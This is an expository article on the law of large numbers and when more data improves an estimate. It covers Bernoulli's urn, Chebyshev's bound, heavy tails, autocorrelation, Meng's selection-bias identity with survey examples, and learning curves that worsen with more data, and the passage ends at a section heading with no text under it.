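# The law of large numbers and stationarity: when more data improves an estimate and when it does not

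## What the law of large numbers guarantees

The law of large numbers is the theorem that the average of many independent observations of the same random quantity settles near that quantity's mean. It lets an insurer price a policy without knowing which customers will die early, and a pollster estimate a national vote from a few thousand interviews. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli proved the earliest version, for events that either happen or don't, in a book published in 1713, eight years after his death. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, traces the theorem's name to an 1837 treatise by the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson.

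People relied on the idea well before anyone proved it. In his foreword to Bernoulli (2005), *On the Law of Large Numbers*, the translator, Oscar Sheynin, describes a seventeenth-century custom of buying annuities (yearly payments for as long as a named person lives) on many young and healthy people at once. The Dutch statesman Johan de Witt held that this secured a profit "without hazard or risk". Any one of them might die within the month, but the average over all of them was nearly certain.

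A forecaster who uses the average of past values to predict future ones relies on the law of large numbers and also assumes that both come from the same process. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity.

### Means, variances and samples

A random quantity is a number that chance determines, such as the score on a die. Its distribution is the list of values it can take, each with its probability. The mean, or expected value, is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. For a fair die it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5, which no single roll can produce.

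The variance measures spread as the mean squared distance from the mean. For a die, whose mean is 3.5, a one or a six lies 2.5 from the mean, a two or a five lies 1.5 away, and a three or a four lies 0.5 away, so the variance is (6.25 + 2.25 + 0.25)/3, or about 2.92. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.71 and gives the typical distance of one roll from the mean.

The same definitions cover events if we score an event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. For example, if we draw a pebble at random from an urn with 30 white pebbles and 20 black ones, and score white as 1, the mean is 0.6, the proportion of white pebbles, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In general, an event with probability p has mean p and variance p(1 − p).

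The sample average of several observations is their sum divided by their number. It is random, since another hundred rolls would usually give a different average. The simplest theory assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no observation affects another and all come from the same distribution. Rolls of one die fit this description closely. So do draws from the urn if the person drawing puts each pebble back, because otherwise each draw would change the odds of the next.

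The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from its average over many repeated samples. Bias is the difference between that average and the quantity being estimated. If a clerk records every six on a fair die as a five, the recorded rolls average 20/6, or about 3.33, in the long run instead of 3.5. More rolls bring the average closer to 3.33, but the bias of 0.17 remains.

### The weak law and its proof

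The weak law of large numbers applies to i.i.d. observations with mean μ. For any margin ε > 0, the probability that the sample average lies ε or more away from μ approaches zero as the number of observations n grows.

The proof is short if the observations also have a finite variance σ². It starts with the variance of a sum. For two observations X and Y, the squared deviation of the sum from its mean is

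(X − μ)² + (Y − μ)² + 2(X − μ)(Y − μ).

The first two terms each have mean σ². The product has mean zero because, when X and Y are independent, its positive and negative values cancel on average. Variances of independent quantities therefore add, so a sum of n independent observations has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the sample average has variance σ²/n.

The other ingredient is an inequality that Irénée-Jules Bienaymé published in 1853 and Pafnuty Chebyshev, whose name it usually bears, in 1867. For any random quantity X with mean μ,

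P(|X − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ variance of X / ε².

To see why, write the variance as a sum over all possible values, each contributing its squared distance from μ times its probability. Throw away the values closer than ε. What remains cannot be larger than the variance, and every squared distance in it is at least ε², so it is at least ε² times the probability of landing that far out. Apply the inequality to the sample average, with its variance of σ²/n, and the result is

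P(|sample average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(nε²).

For a fixed margin the right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows, which is the weak law.

The bound holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but this generality makes it loose. The LibreTexts chapter *Discrete Random Variables* gives the example of an event with probability 0.3. After 100 trials, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the chance of the observed share lying between 0.2 and 0.4 is at least 0.79, while the true chance is about 0.96. The law itself does not require a finite variance. In 1929 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin proved it for i.i.d. observations with only a finite mean, though without a finite variance this simple bound on how fast the average settles is not available.

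### The strong law

The weak law applies to each sample size separately, making a large error improbable at n = 10,000 and still more improbable at n = 1,000,000. It does not rule out that the running average of a single record, extended forever, will stray outside the margin again and again at ever longer intervals. Under the strong law, the running average converges to the mean μ with probability one, so it eventually enters any band around μ, however narrow, and stays there.

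For i.i.d. observations with a finite mean, both the weak and strong laws hold, so they differ only when the distribution changes from one observation to the next. In an example from LibreTexts, the observations are independent, and observation i equals i or −i, each with probability 1/(2i log i), and zero otherwise. The chance of a jump (a nonzero value) is about one in 460 at the hundredth observation. Jumps become rare quickly enough for the weak law to hold. But their probabilities add up to infinity, so jumps keep occurring indefinitely, and each one moves the running average by about 1, because a jump of size n is divided by n observations. The average is therefore very likely to be close to zero at any given late observation, but it does not converge to zero, so the strong law fails.

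Every record is finite, so a forecaster with i.i.d. data needs to know how quickly the error shrinks as the record grows. Bernoulli worked on this problem.

### Bernoulli's urn

In *The Art of Conjecturing*, Bernoulli imagined an urn with 3,000 white tokens and 2,000 black ones. The person drawing tokens does not know these numbers. For the calculation, Bernoulli used 30 and 20 instead, which keeps the true share of white at 30/50. He allowed an error of 1/50 and asked how many draws would make the observed share more than 1,000 times as likely to fall between 29/50 and 31/50 as outside that range.

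Bernoulli counted outcomes using the expansion of (30 + 20)^N, whose terms give the relative chances of every possible number of white tokens in N draws. The terms are largest where the share of white is exactly three fifths, and they shrink on both sides. He bounded the ratio between the terms inside the limits and the terms outside, treating each side separately. He found that 24,728 draws were enough to control an excess of white and 25,550 to control a shortage, so he took the larger number.

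Chebyshev's inequality gives a much looser bound. With a variance of 0.24 and a margin of 0.02, it bounds the probability of a miss by 0.24/(N × 0.0004), or 600/N. Odds of 1,000 to 1 mean a miss probability of 1/1,001, so the bound requires N to be at least 600,600. The sample size actually needed is roughly a hundredth of that. Most of the other figures below come from Seneta, who recomputed the example.

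| Method | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| Chebyshev's inequality | 600,600 |
| Bernoulli's bound (1713) | 25,550 |
| A separate bound that Chebyshev published in 1846 | 12,242 |
| Karl Pearson's refinement of Bernoulli's proof (1925) | 6,502 |
| Normal approximation (a bell curve in place of the exact probabilities) | 6,498 |
| Exact calculation by computer | 6,491 |

Sheynin's foreword to Bernoulli reports that Pearson, an English statistician, called the estimate of 25,550 draws "crude" and thought it would ruin anyone who applied it. Sheynin answers that the achievement was proving that some finite number suffices, whatever the number. Bernoulli's formula also has the advantage that each tenfold rise in the odds requires only 5,708 more draws, giving 31,258 for odds of 10,000 to 1 and 36,966 for 100,000 to 1. Chebyshev's inequality requires about ten times as many draws for each tenfold rise.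 Bernoulli's argument uses the fact that large errors become exponentially rare in a long run of draws, which cannot be derived from the variance alone.

All these figures assume a known share of white pebbles, whereas Bernoulli wanted to find an unknown share from the draws. A large enough sample can still be chosen without knowing the share, because the variance p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the colors are evenly split. Using that value in the normal approximation, Seneta calculates that 6,767 draws are enough for any mixture of pebbles.

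### The square-root rule, and streaks

Since the sample average has variance σ²/n, its standard error is σ/√n. Four times the data halves the error, and a hundred times the data cuts it to a tenth. The average of 100 rolls of a die typically differs from 3.5 by about 0.17, compared with about 0.085 for 400 rolls and 0.017 for 10,000. In Bernoulli's urn, halving the permitted error to 1/100 raises the number of draws needed from about 6,500 to about 26,000.

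Intuition about the effect of sample size is poor. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would record more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. Of these students, 53 answered that the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. If boys and girls are equally likely, the standard error of the daily share of boys is 7 percentage points in the large hospital and 13 in the small one, so the small hospital should have about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25.

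Another mistake is called the "law of averages". A gambler who has seen a long run of red at roulette expects black, thinking the colors must even out. Their proportions do even out, but the law of large numbers does not imply that a run of black will cancel the run of red. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads ten times in a row. On average, the next 990 flips bring 495 heads, for a total of 505 in 1,000, or 50.5 percent. After 100,000 flips, the expected total is 50,005, or 50.005 percent. The expected lead of heads over tails is still ten, but it is a much smaller share of the flips. As Tversky and Kahneman put it, deviations "are merely diluted".

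The gap between the number of heads and half the number of flips tends to grow as the flips continue, even though the share of heads approaches one half. In n flips, the gap is typically about half the square root of n, which is 5 heads in 100 flips and 50 heads in 10,000. The mathematician John Kerrich once flipped a coin 10,000 times and counted 5,067 heads. His surplus was 67 heads, but his share of heads was off by only 0.67 of a percentage point, compared with a typical 5 points in 100 flips. The law therefore doesn't imply that a gambler who bets the same amount on every flip will be back at zero after a long enough evening, because it applies to the share of heads and not the count.

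### The three parts of a forecast's error

So far the target has been the mean. A forecaster usually wants something harder, the next observation itself. Call that observation Y, and let the forecast be an estimate m computed from past data. If m̄ is the long-run average of m over all the samples that the process might have produced, then

Y − m = (Y − μ) + (μ − m̄) + (m̄ − m).

Square both sides and take the mean. The cross terms drop out, because the next observation is independent of the past sample and because both Y − μ and m̄ − m average zero. What is left is

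expected squared error = σ² + (m̄ − μ)² + variance of m.

The term σ² is the irreducible noise, the randomness of the next observation, which no amount of past data removes. The term (m̄ − μ)² is the squared bias. The variance of m is the square of the standard error and reflects the chance involved in drawing the past sample. EPFL's course page *error decomposition* attributes most of the trouble people have with the formula to confusing these two sources of chance, the next observation and the past sample.

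The table shows how the parts behave for the die and the careless clerk. It gives the expected squared error of using the average of past rolls to forecast the next one, when the clerk has recorded every six as a five. The last column gives the total for a clerk who makes no mistakes.

| Past rolls | Irreducible noise | Variance of the estimate | Squared bias | Total | Total with a correct record |
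|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.917 | 0.222 | 0.028 | 3.167 | 3.208 |
| 100 | 2.917 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 2.967 | 2.946 |
| 10,000 | 2.917 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 2.945 | 2.917 |

More i.i.d. data is guaranteed to reduce only the variance of the estimate. The variance falls from 0.222 with ten rolls to almost zero, while the squared bias stays at 0.028 and exceeds the variance after 80 rolls. With ten rolls, the faulty record gives a better forecast than an accurate one, because merging the fives and sixes makes the recorded values less spread out, and this reduces the variance by more than the squared bias adds to the error.

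Bias also arises when the forecaster fits the wrong kind of model. EPFL gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. With more data, the forecaster estimates the best straight line more precisely, but that line still doesn't match the curve.

Even with a perfect record, most of the error in predicting a single roll is noise. Going from 10 past rolls to 10,000 lowers the typical miss, the square root of the total, only from 1.79 to 1.71, so someone who bets on single rolls gains little from the extra 9,990. The seventeenth-century annuity buyer was better placed because the target was the average of many future outcomes, in which the noise cancels as well. The buyer's main remaining concern would be any bias in the life tables.

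### Whether real data meet the conditions

The results above follow from assumptions about the source of the data, and the mathematics cannot show whether a given source satisfies them. Andrei Markov, who organized the celebration of the law's two hundredth anniversary in St. Petersburg in 1913, was irritated when a fellow speaker treated the law as a fact about society. According to Seneta, Markov saw the law as a theorem that, under specific conditions, reflects the regularity people observe in large numbers but does not explain that regularity.

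Bernoulli needed the same kind of assumption as soon as he applied his theorem to cases other than drawing from an urn. He argued that if 200 out of 300 people of the same age and build as a certain Titius died within ten years, one may safely conclude that Titius is twice as likely to die within ten years as to survive them. He added that the past cases must have occurred in similar circumstances. The theorem cannot be used to check that similarity, and the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz challenged him on this point in their letters.

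Coin flips are the textbook example of i.i.d. data, but in a large experiment they were slightly dependent. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 flips by 48 people to test a physical model, which predicts that a wobble in the spin makes a coin land on the side that faced up at the start about 51 percent of the time. The share of heads was 0.5001, but the coins landed on their starting side in 50.77 percent of flips, about nine standard errors above one half. Within each sequence of about a hundred flips, people started each new flip from the side that had just come up, so a head made another head slightly more likely.

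The flips were not identically distributed either. Individual flippers' same-side rates ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 percent, and the same-side tendency weakened with practice. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for differences between people, the plausible range for the overall same-side probability widened from 0.506–0.509 to 0.505–0.515. The hundreds of thousands of flips therefore gave a less precise estimate than their number alone would suggest.

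Earlier experimenters had little chance of noticing the same-side bias. Two students, Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku, flipped 20,000 times each, Larwood always starting from heads and Ku always from tails. They got 10,231 and 10,014 same-side landings, which left the question open. Kerrich did not record the starting side. Even if he had, his 10,000 flips would have given a standard error of half a percentage point, too large to reliably detect a bias of about three quarters of a point.

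## Larger samples from an unchanging source: heavy tails, dependence and bias

The square-root rule holds for independent observations with a finite variance and no bias. A process can remain unchanged and still break one of these conditions, in which case extra data improves the estimate far less than the rule implies, or not at all. Rare extreme values may account for much of the mean, neighboring observations may largely repeat one another, or the data collection may favor some values over others. Some common methods of fitting a model also forecast worse, on average, as the sample grows, even when the data are i.i.d.

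### Heavy tails

A lamp one meter from an endless straight wall spins and flashes at random moments. An observer marks where each flash hits the wall and measures the mark's position from the point nearest the lamp. Half of the marks lie within a meter of that point. But a beam almost parallel to the wall travels far before it hits, so about 6 percent of the marks lie more than 10 meters out, 0.6 percent more than 100 meters out and 0.06 percent more than a kilometer out. The positions follow the Cauchy distribution, named after the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy.

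The average of a million Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value. The average has an even chance of lying more than a meter from the center and a 6 percent chance of lying more than 10 meters away. The chance that a single flash lands more than n meters out is about 0.64/n, so n flashes contain on average 0.64 that land that far out. One such flash alone shifts the average by more than a meter. A larger sample reduces the effect of each extreme value on the average, but it also tends to contain larger extremes.

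The exact proof uses the characteristic function of a distribution, which is the mean of e^(itX) as a function of t and determines the distribution. For the Cauchy distribution it is e^(−|t|). Adding independent quantities multiplies their characteristic functions, and dividing the sum by n replaces t with t/n. The average of n independent values therefore has the characteristic function (e^(−|t|/n))^n = e^(−|t|), so it has the same distribution as a single value.

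This does not contradict the law of large numbers, because the Cauchy distribution has no mean. Far from zero, the probability of values near x is roughly proportional to 1/x², so their contribution to the mean is roughly proportional to 1/x. These contributions add up to infinity in size on each side of zero.

Some less extreme distributions have a mean but an infinite variance. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe incomes. An observation exceeds x with probability 1/x^a, for any x of at least 1. The tail exponent a is smaller for heavier tails. The mean is a/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and the variance is finite only if a is greater than 2. For exponents between 1 and 2, Khinchin's version of the weak law applies, so the sample average settles near the mean, but slowly.

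The rate follows from the size of the largest observation. A single observation exceeds n^(1/a) with probability 1/n, so the largest of n observations is typically about that size. Values of this size dominate the error in the sum, so the error in the average shrinks as n^(1/a)/n, which is n to the power −(1 − 1/a). Halving it takes 2^(a/(a−1)) times as much data.

| Tail exponent a | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
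|---|---|---|
| Any distribution with finite variance | n^(−0.5) | 4 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 8 times |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.20) | 32 times |
| 1.16 | n^(−0.14) | about 150 times |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | about 2,000 times |

A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.16 matches the "80/20 rule", in which the top fifth of people hold four fifths of the wealth. If its minimum value is 1, its mean is 7.25. The top one in a thousand values supply 39 percent of that mean, and a sample of 100 observations has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. Samples that contain none have an expected average of about 4.5. The other samples overshoot, sometimes enormously, which leaves the sample average unbiased, but a forecaster with a single record will most likely underestimate the mean. The forecaster also has little warning of the error, because a sample without the extreme values has a small spread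 as well as a low average.

How much does this matter at realistic sample sizes? Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposed a measure called κ (kappa). Let M(n) be the average absolute distance of a sum of n observations from its mean. For the normal distribution M(n) grows as the square root of n. Taleb defines κ by

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ)),

so κ is 0 for the normal distribution and 1 when averaging brings no benefit. A Pareto distribution with exponent 3 has a finite variance, and in a long enough record the square-root rule applies to it. Yet its κ is 0.465 for the step from one observation to two, and still 0.281 over the first hundred. Taleb considers any value above 0.15 a sign that the normal approximation is unreliable. Results for samples of this intermediate size are what his book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), calls "the laws of medium numbers".

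Taleb also converts κ into sample sizes. He calculates that matching the stability of 30 normal observations takes 120 observations from a Student t distribution (a bell shape with heavy tails) with exponent 3, or 543 from a Pareto distribution with the same exponent. Both figures are too high because the shortcut formula behind them doesn't follow from the definition of κ. Solving the definition directly, with his own values of κ for 30 observations, gives about 45 and 70. The same problem affects his estimate for the 80/20 case, where he uses an exponent of 1.14 and gets more than a billion additional observations. The rate derived above still gives about a million observations to match 30 normal ones.

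### Dependence

Suppose a process draws its first value at random and then repeats it forever. Every observation has the same mean and variance, but a million observations give no more information than the first one. *The World's Simplest Ergodic Theorem* (2010), a teaching note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, illustrates the problem with a reader who doubts a newspaper story and learns nothing by checking it against another copy of the same paper.

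Real series usually lie somewhere between identical copies and independent draws, and the proof of the weak law shows how to place them. The proof relied on the product of two observations' deviations having mean zero. That mean is called the covariance, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together. The variance of an average of n observations is the sum of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs, divided by n². In n of these pairs an observation meets itself, which contributes the variance σ². If the covariance of two observations depends only on the time gap h between them, we can write it as σ² times a correlation r(h). There are n − h pairs of observations at each gap, and each counts twice, so

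variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × the sum over h of (1 − h/n) r(h)].

If the correlations fade quickly enough, the bracket in a long record approaches

τ = 1 + 2 × (r(1) + r(2) + r(3) + …).

Shalizi (2021), in *A Simple Non-Stationary Mean Ergodic Theorem*, calls τ the correlation time. The variance of the average is σ²τ/n, the same as for n/τ independent observations, so n/τ is the effective sample size. The square-root rule still holds, but it applies to this much smaller number.

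Suppose each value keeps 0.9 of the previous value's deviation from the mean and adds a fresh random disturbance. The correlation is 0.9 at a gap of one, 0.81 at two, 0.729 at three and so on, which sums to 9. So τ is 19, and 1,000 observations are worth about 53 independent ones. The standard error is 0.14σ, while assuming independence would give 0.03σ. In general, when each value keeps a share φ of the previous deviation, τ = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

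| Share of the last deviation kept | τ | What 1,000 observations are worth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 5 |

The first row shows that dependence can also improve an estimate. If a high value tends to be followed by a low one, the errors cancel faster than they would if the draws were independent.

The forecaster has to observe for longer to gain information, because measuring more often over the same period doesn't raise the effective sample size. Suppose the 1,000 observations in the fourth row are daily, and the forecaster takes ten measurements a day over the same 1,000 days instead. The record grows to 10,000 observations, but each retains about 0.99 (the tenth root of 0.9) of the previous one's deviation from the mean. As a result, τ rises to about 190 and the effective sample size is still 53.

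Economists face this problem with quarterly statistics. Shalizi's *The World's Simplest Ergodic Theorem* examines the growth rate of US economic output over the 252 quarters from 1947 to the start of 2010. After the trend is removed, the correlations at gaps of one quarter or more add up to just over ten. In the notation used here, τ is therefore a little over 21, and the 63 years of data are equivalent to "11 or 12 independent data points". Even this estimate relies on the assumption that economic fluctuations follow the same probabilities throughout, which Shalizi calls absurd.

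By contrast, the dependence that Bartoš and colleagues found among coin flips had little effect. Successive results have a correlation of about 0.015, which makes τ about 1.03, equivalent to losing 3 percent of the sample.

The formula fails if the correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite, as some hydrologists believe happens in river records. The average may still settle, but more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Shalizi's general condition for the average to settle is that the sum of all n² covariances must grow more slowly than n². For the copies of one newspaper the sum grows exactly as n², and in a random walk, where no disturbance ever fades, it grows faster. The earliest version of this result Shalizi could find is in a paper by G. I. Taylor, read to the London Mathematical Society in 1920.

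### Biased selection

Heavy tails and dependence slow an average's convergence to the true value, whereas biased selection makes it converge to a different value. The careless clerk who recorded sixes as fives introduced one kind of bias, but in surveys bias usually arises because the people who end up in the data differ from those who don't.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, found an exact expression for the resulting error. Take a population of N people, each with some value, of whom n are in the data. Then

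sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

σ is the standard deviation of the values across the population, which measures how hard the problem is. If everyone had the same value, one person would be enough. The middle factor depends on the quantity of data and falls to zero when the data cover everybody. The first factor, ρ, measures the quality of the data. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and a score that is 1 if the person is in the data and 0 if not. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be included.

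To derive the identity, let f = n/N be the fraction of the population in the data. The sample average equals the population average of score times value, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of the values leaves the covariance of score and value, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the score is √(f(1 − f)), as for the pebbles in Bernoulli's urn. Dividing by f gives ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ. Because the derivation uses only algebra, it requires no assumption about how the data arose, as long as the recorded values are correct.

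When a surveyor picks people at random, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is about 1/√N. If the sample is a small fraction of the population, N then cancels in the identity and the typical error is σ/√n. This is why a poll of a thousand people works as well for a large country as for a small one. But when people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ can be much larger than 1/√N, which is less than 0.0001 for the US electorate. If ρ stays fixed as the population grows, the error grows in proportion to √N when measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations.

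The identity also gives an effective sample size, the size of a random sample with the same expected squared error. It is approximately

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

The number of people in the data matters only through f, the fraction of the population they make up. If ρ is 0.05, data covering half of a population give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random respondents, even when that half is 115 million people, as it is for eligible voters in the United States.

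Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly guessed that all the late polls together had collected the opinions of 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. If half of voters favored Donald Trump, and 0.95 percent of them told a pollster their preference compared with 1.05 percent of the other voters, this difference of a tenth of a percentage point would make ρ about −0.005. The combined polls would then put Trump's support at 47.5 percent instead of 50, a typical error for a random sample of 400. The usual formula would give a standard error of 0.03 points, so the estimate would be about 76 standard errors from the truth. More polls of the same kind would leave the estimate at 47.5 percent as long as the two groups responded in the same proportions.

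Meng got the figure of −0.005 by comparing the answers in a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, with actual votes. The larger a state's electorate, the further the real Trump share tended to lie from the survey's 95 percent confidence interval (the range that should contain the truth 95 times in 100). He mainly used the raw answers, but pollsters normally give more weight to people from under-represented groups. Good weights reduce ρ, but they also make the estimate more variable, and Meng thinks it hardly possible for them to bring ρ down to the level of random sampling.

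Biased data can still be the better choice if they cover most of the population. Meng compares a random survey of 1 percent of a population, in which 60 percent respond, with an administrative file that covers 80 percent of it. The file is more accurate unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the file covers only half the population, the factor drops to 13.

### Vaccination surveys

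No one can compute ρ from the data alone, because everybody in the data has a score of 1. The calculation also needs the true population figure from an outside source, which is rarely available. For COVID-19 vaccination, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the number of adults who had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with that count.

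| Survey | How it reached people | Responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by mail | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The two large surveys overestimated vaccination throughout the period, and their margins of error were tiny. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were wide, and 10 out of 11 contained the CDC's figure. Bradley and colleagues calculate that a week of Facebook responses in April 2021 had an effective sample size below 10. A random sample of ten people from a half-vaccinated population has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is about as large as the Facebook survey's error. The Household Pulse's effective sample size was more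 than 99 percent smaller than its actual sample size. The CDC's count may itself be off, so Bradley and colleagues also tested how their results would change if it were wrong by 5 or 10 percent in either direction.

Weighting explains part of the gap. Facebook's weights did not account for education, and people with no more than a high school education made up 21 percent of its weighted sample, compared with 39 percent of adults. These people were less likely to have had a dose. But the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, roughly as Facebook did. The reweighted wave overestimated vaccination by 2 points, at a time when the Facebook survey was off by 11. So most of the difference came from whom the surveys reached. Axios-Ipsos recruited from a nearly complete list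 of postal addresses and gave tablets to panelists without internet access, though such panelists made up only about 1 percent of its respondents.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that ρ in particular says little about how well a survey tracks trends. The Facebook survey's stated aim was to compare places, times and groups, but it did this poorly for vaccination too. It exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level, and the rank correlation between its ordering of the states and the CDC's was only 0.31 in March (1 would be perfect agreement), though it was 0.78 by May. The reply objects more convincingly that ρ takes no account of errors other than biased sampling. Bradley and colleagues computed ρ from the total error, including any effect of a badly worded question, for example,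 and they acknowledge that this makes it a general index of quality and no longer strictly a correlation.

Surveys elsewhere had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* covers India between May and September 2021, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, and one with 2,700 was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and the confidence intervals of 29 surveys missed the official figure. Small samples can be biased too. Of three other small or medium-sized online surveys in the US that Bradley and colleagues examined, two missed the CDC's figure. A small survey does at least have a wide margin of error, whereas a large one, Meng warns, can make us more confident in a wrong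 estimate.

### Fitted models that get worse with more data

With i.i.d. data and a finite variance, the expected squared error of the sample average falls with each new observation. For some sensible forecasting methods, the error doesn't always fall as data are added, even when we average it over all the samples that the process might have produced, although most people assume it does.

*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) gives a simple case in which more data makes a forecast worse. A forecaster who considers every bias of a coin equally likely starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2. After one flip, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence) moves this to 2/3 if the coin landed heads and 1/3 if it landed tails. If the coin is fair, the first flip therefore makes a correct forecast wrong, whichever way it lands, and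 the forecast returns to 1/2 only as the flips accumulate. Data still improve the forecast on average over all the coins that the forecaster thought possible.

More data can increase the expected error even without a lucky first guess like the coin forecaster's. In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) studied methods that choose the model with the smallest average error on the sample, such as least squares, which uses squared error. They proved that when least squares fits a straight line through the origin, for any sample size there is a process for which one more i.i.d. observation makes the expected error larger.

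One of their examples has only two possible data points. The common one has input 0.1 and output 1. The rare one has input 1 and output 1, and occurs with probability 1 in 100,000. A sample containing only common points gives a line with slope 10, which forecasts the common point perfectly. One rare point among ten observations lowers the slope to 1.7, because least squares is very sensitive to points far from the origin, and the forecast for the common point drops from 1 to 0.17. The chance of including a rare point rises in proportion to the sample size, while the error that point causes at first shrinks more slowly. The expected squared error therefore rises from about 0.0008 with one observation to 0.0010 with a hundred before it begins to fall.

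The same theorem covers lines fitted by minimizing absolute errors and a standard method of classification. Estimating the variance of a normal distribution with a known mean has the same defect, but estimating the mean with a known variance does not, provided the data are bounded. Loog and colleagues point out that these results are consistent with the usual guarantees of learning theory, which set an upper bound on the error. That bound falls as the sample grows, but the error can still rise and fall beneath it.

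Accuracy deteriorates much more when the number of observations is close to the number of coefficients in the model. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, considers an outcome that depends on 1,000 independent input variables plus a little noise. The forecaster estimates 1,000 weights by least squares and, when several sets of weights fit equally well, chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. If the true weights have a sum of squares of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, Nakkiran's formulas give the following expected squared errors, excluding the irreducible noise.

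| Observations | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

A forecaster with 990 observations does no better than one who has none and always forecasts zero, and has five times the error of one with 900. When there are far fewer observations than weights, many sets of weights reproduce the data exactly, and some of those sets contain only small weights. With 1,000 observations, as many as there are weights, only one set reproduces the data, and its weights must be very large because they also have to fit the noise. Beyond 1,000, no set of weights can match every observation, and the noise begins to average out. As observations are added, the bias in the earlier decomposition falls steadily toward zero, while the variance of the estimate rises to a peak and then falls.

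Loog and Viering trace the discovery of this peak to 1989. They also describe a worse pattern, "dipping", in which the error falls, then rises and never returns to its lowest value, even with infinite data. Dipping requires both that none of the models the method can fit matches the true relationship and that the method minimizes a different kind of error from the one the forecaster cares about. For example, a classifier may minimize squared error when the forecaster cares about the number of wrong labels.

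In an earlier collection of results on real datasets, the large majority of error curves appeared well behaved. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested this on 265 datasets, with four times as many sample sizes per curve and a strict statistical test. About 14 percent of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error rose somewhere or that the gains from extra data failed to diminish steadily. The share was 1.5 percent for decision trees, 3 percent for random forests and 5.3 percent for logistic regression, but 28 percent for a simple neural network and 38 percent for linear discriminant analysis, a classical way of separating groups with a straight boundary. Rescaling the inputs rarely helped. Most curves behaved well, so a forecaster can usually expect more i.i.d. data to help, but with some standard methods it is worth checking.

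One remedy is to penalize large weights, which cause the peak at 1,000 observations. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) shows that the best possible penalty removes the peak, at least for inputs like those in Nakkiran's example. But the strength of the penalty matters. In one of the two-point examples of Loog and colleagues, adding a small penalty produced a rise in error that did not occur without it.

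A more general remedy is to refit on the larger sample, compare the old and new models on data set aside for the comparison, and switch only if the new one is significantly better. With high probability, a classifier's error rate then never rises. However, a cautious forecaster may also keep an old model when the new one is better, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) raises the question of whether steady improvement always requires slower learning. Mhammedi's *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) shows that it need not, since a method that sets no data aside can guarantee steady improvement with error bounds that shrink as fast as the usual ones.

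For classification, theorists have since proved that any method can be converted into one whose expected error rate never rises as the sample grows. Regression, which predicts quantities, is harder because a single error can be arbitrarily large. When Loog and Viering wrote their survey, it was still unknown whether any regression method that finds the right answer in the long run also improves with every observation.

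## Stationarity and ergodicity

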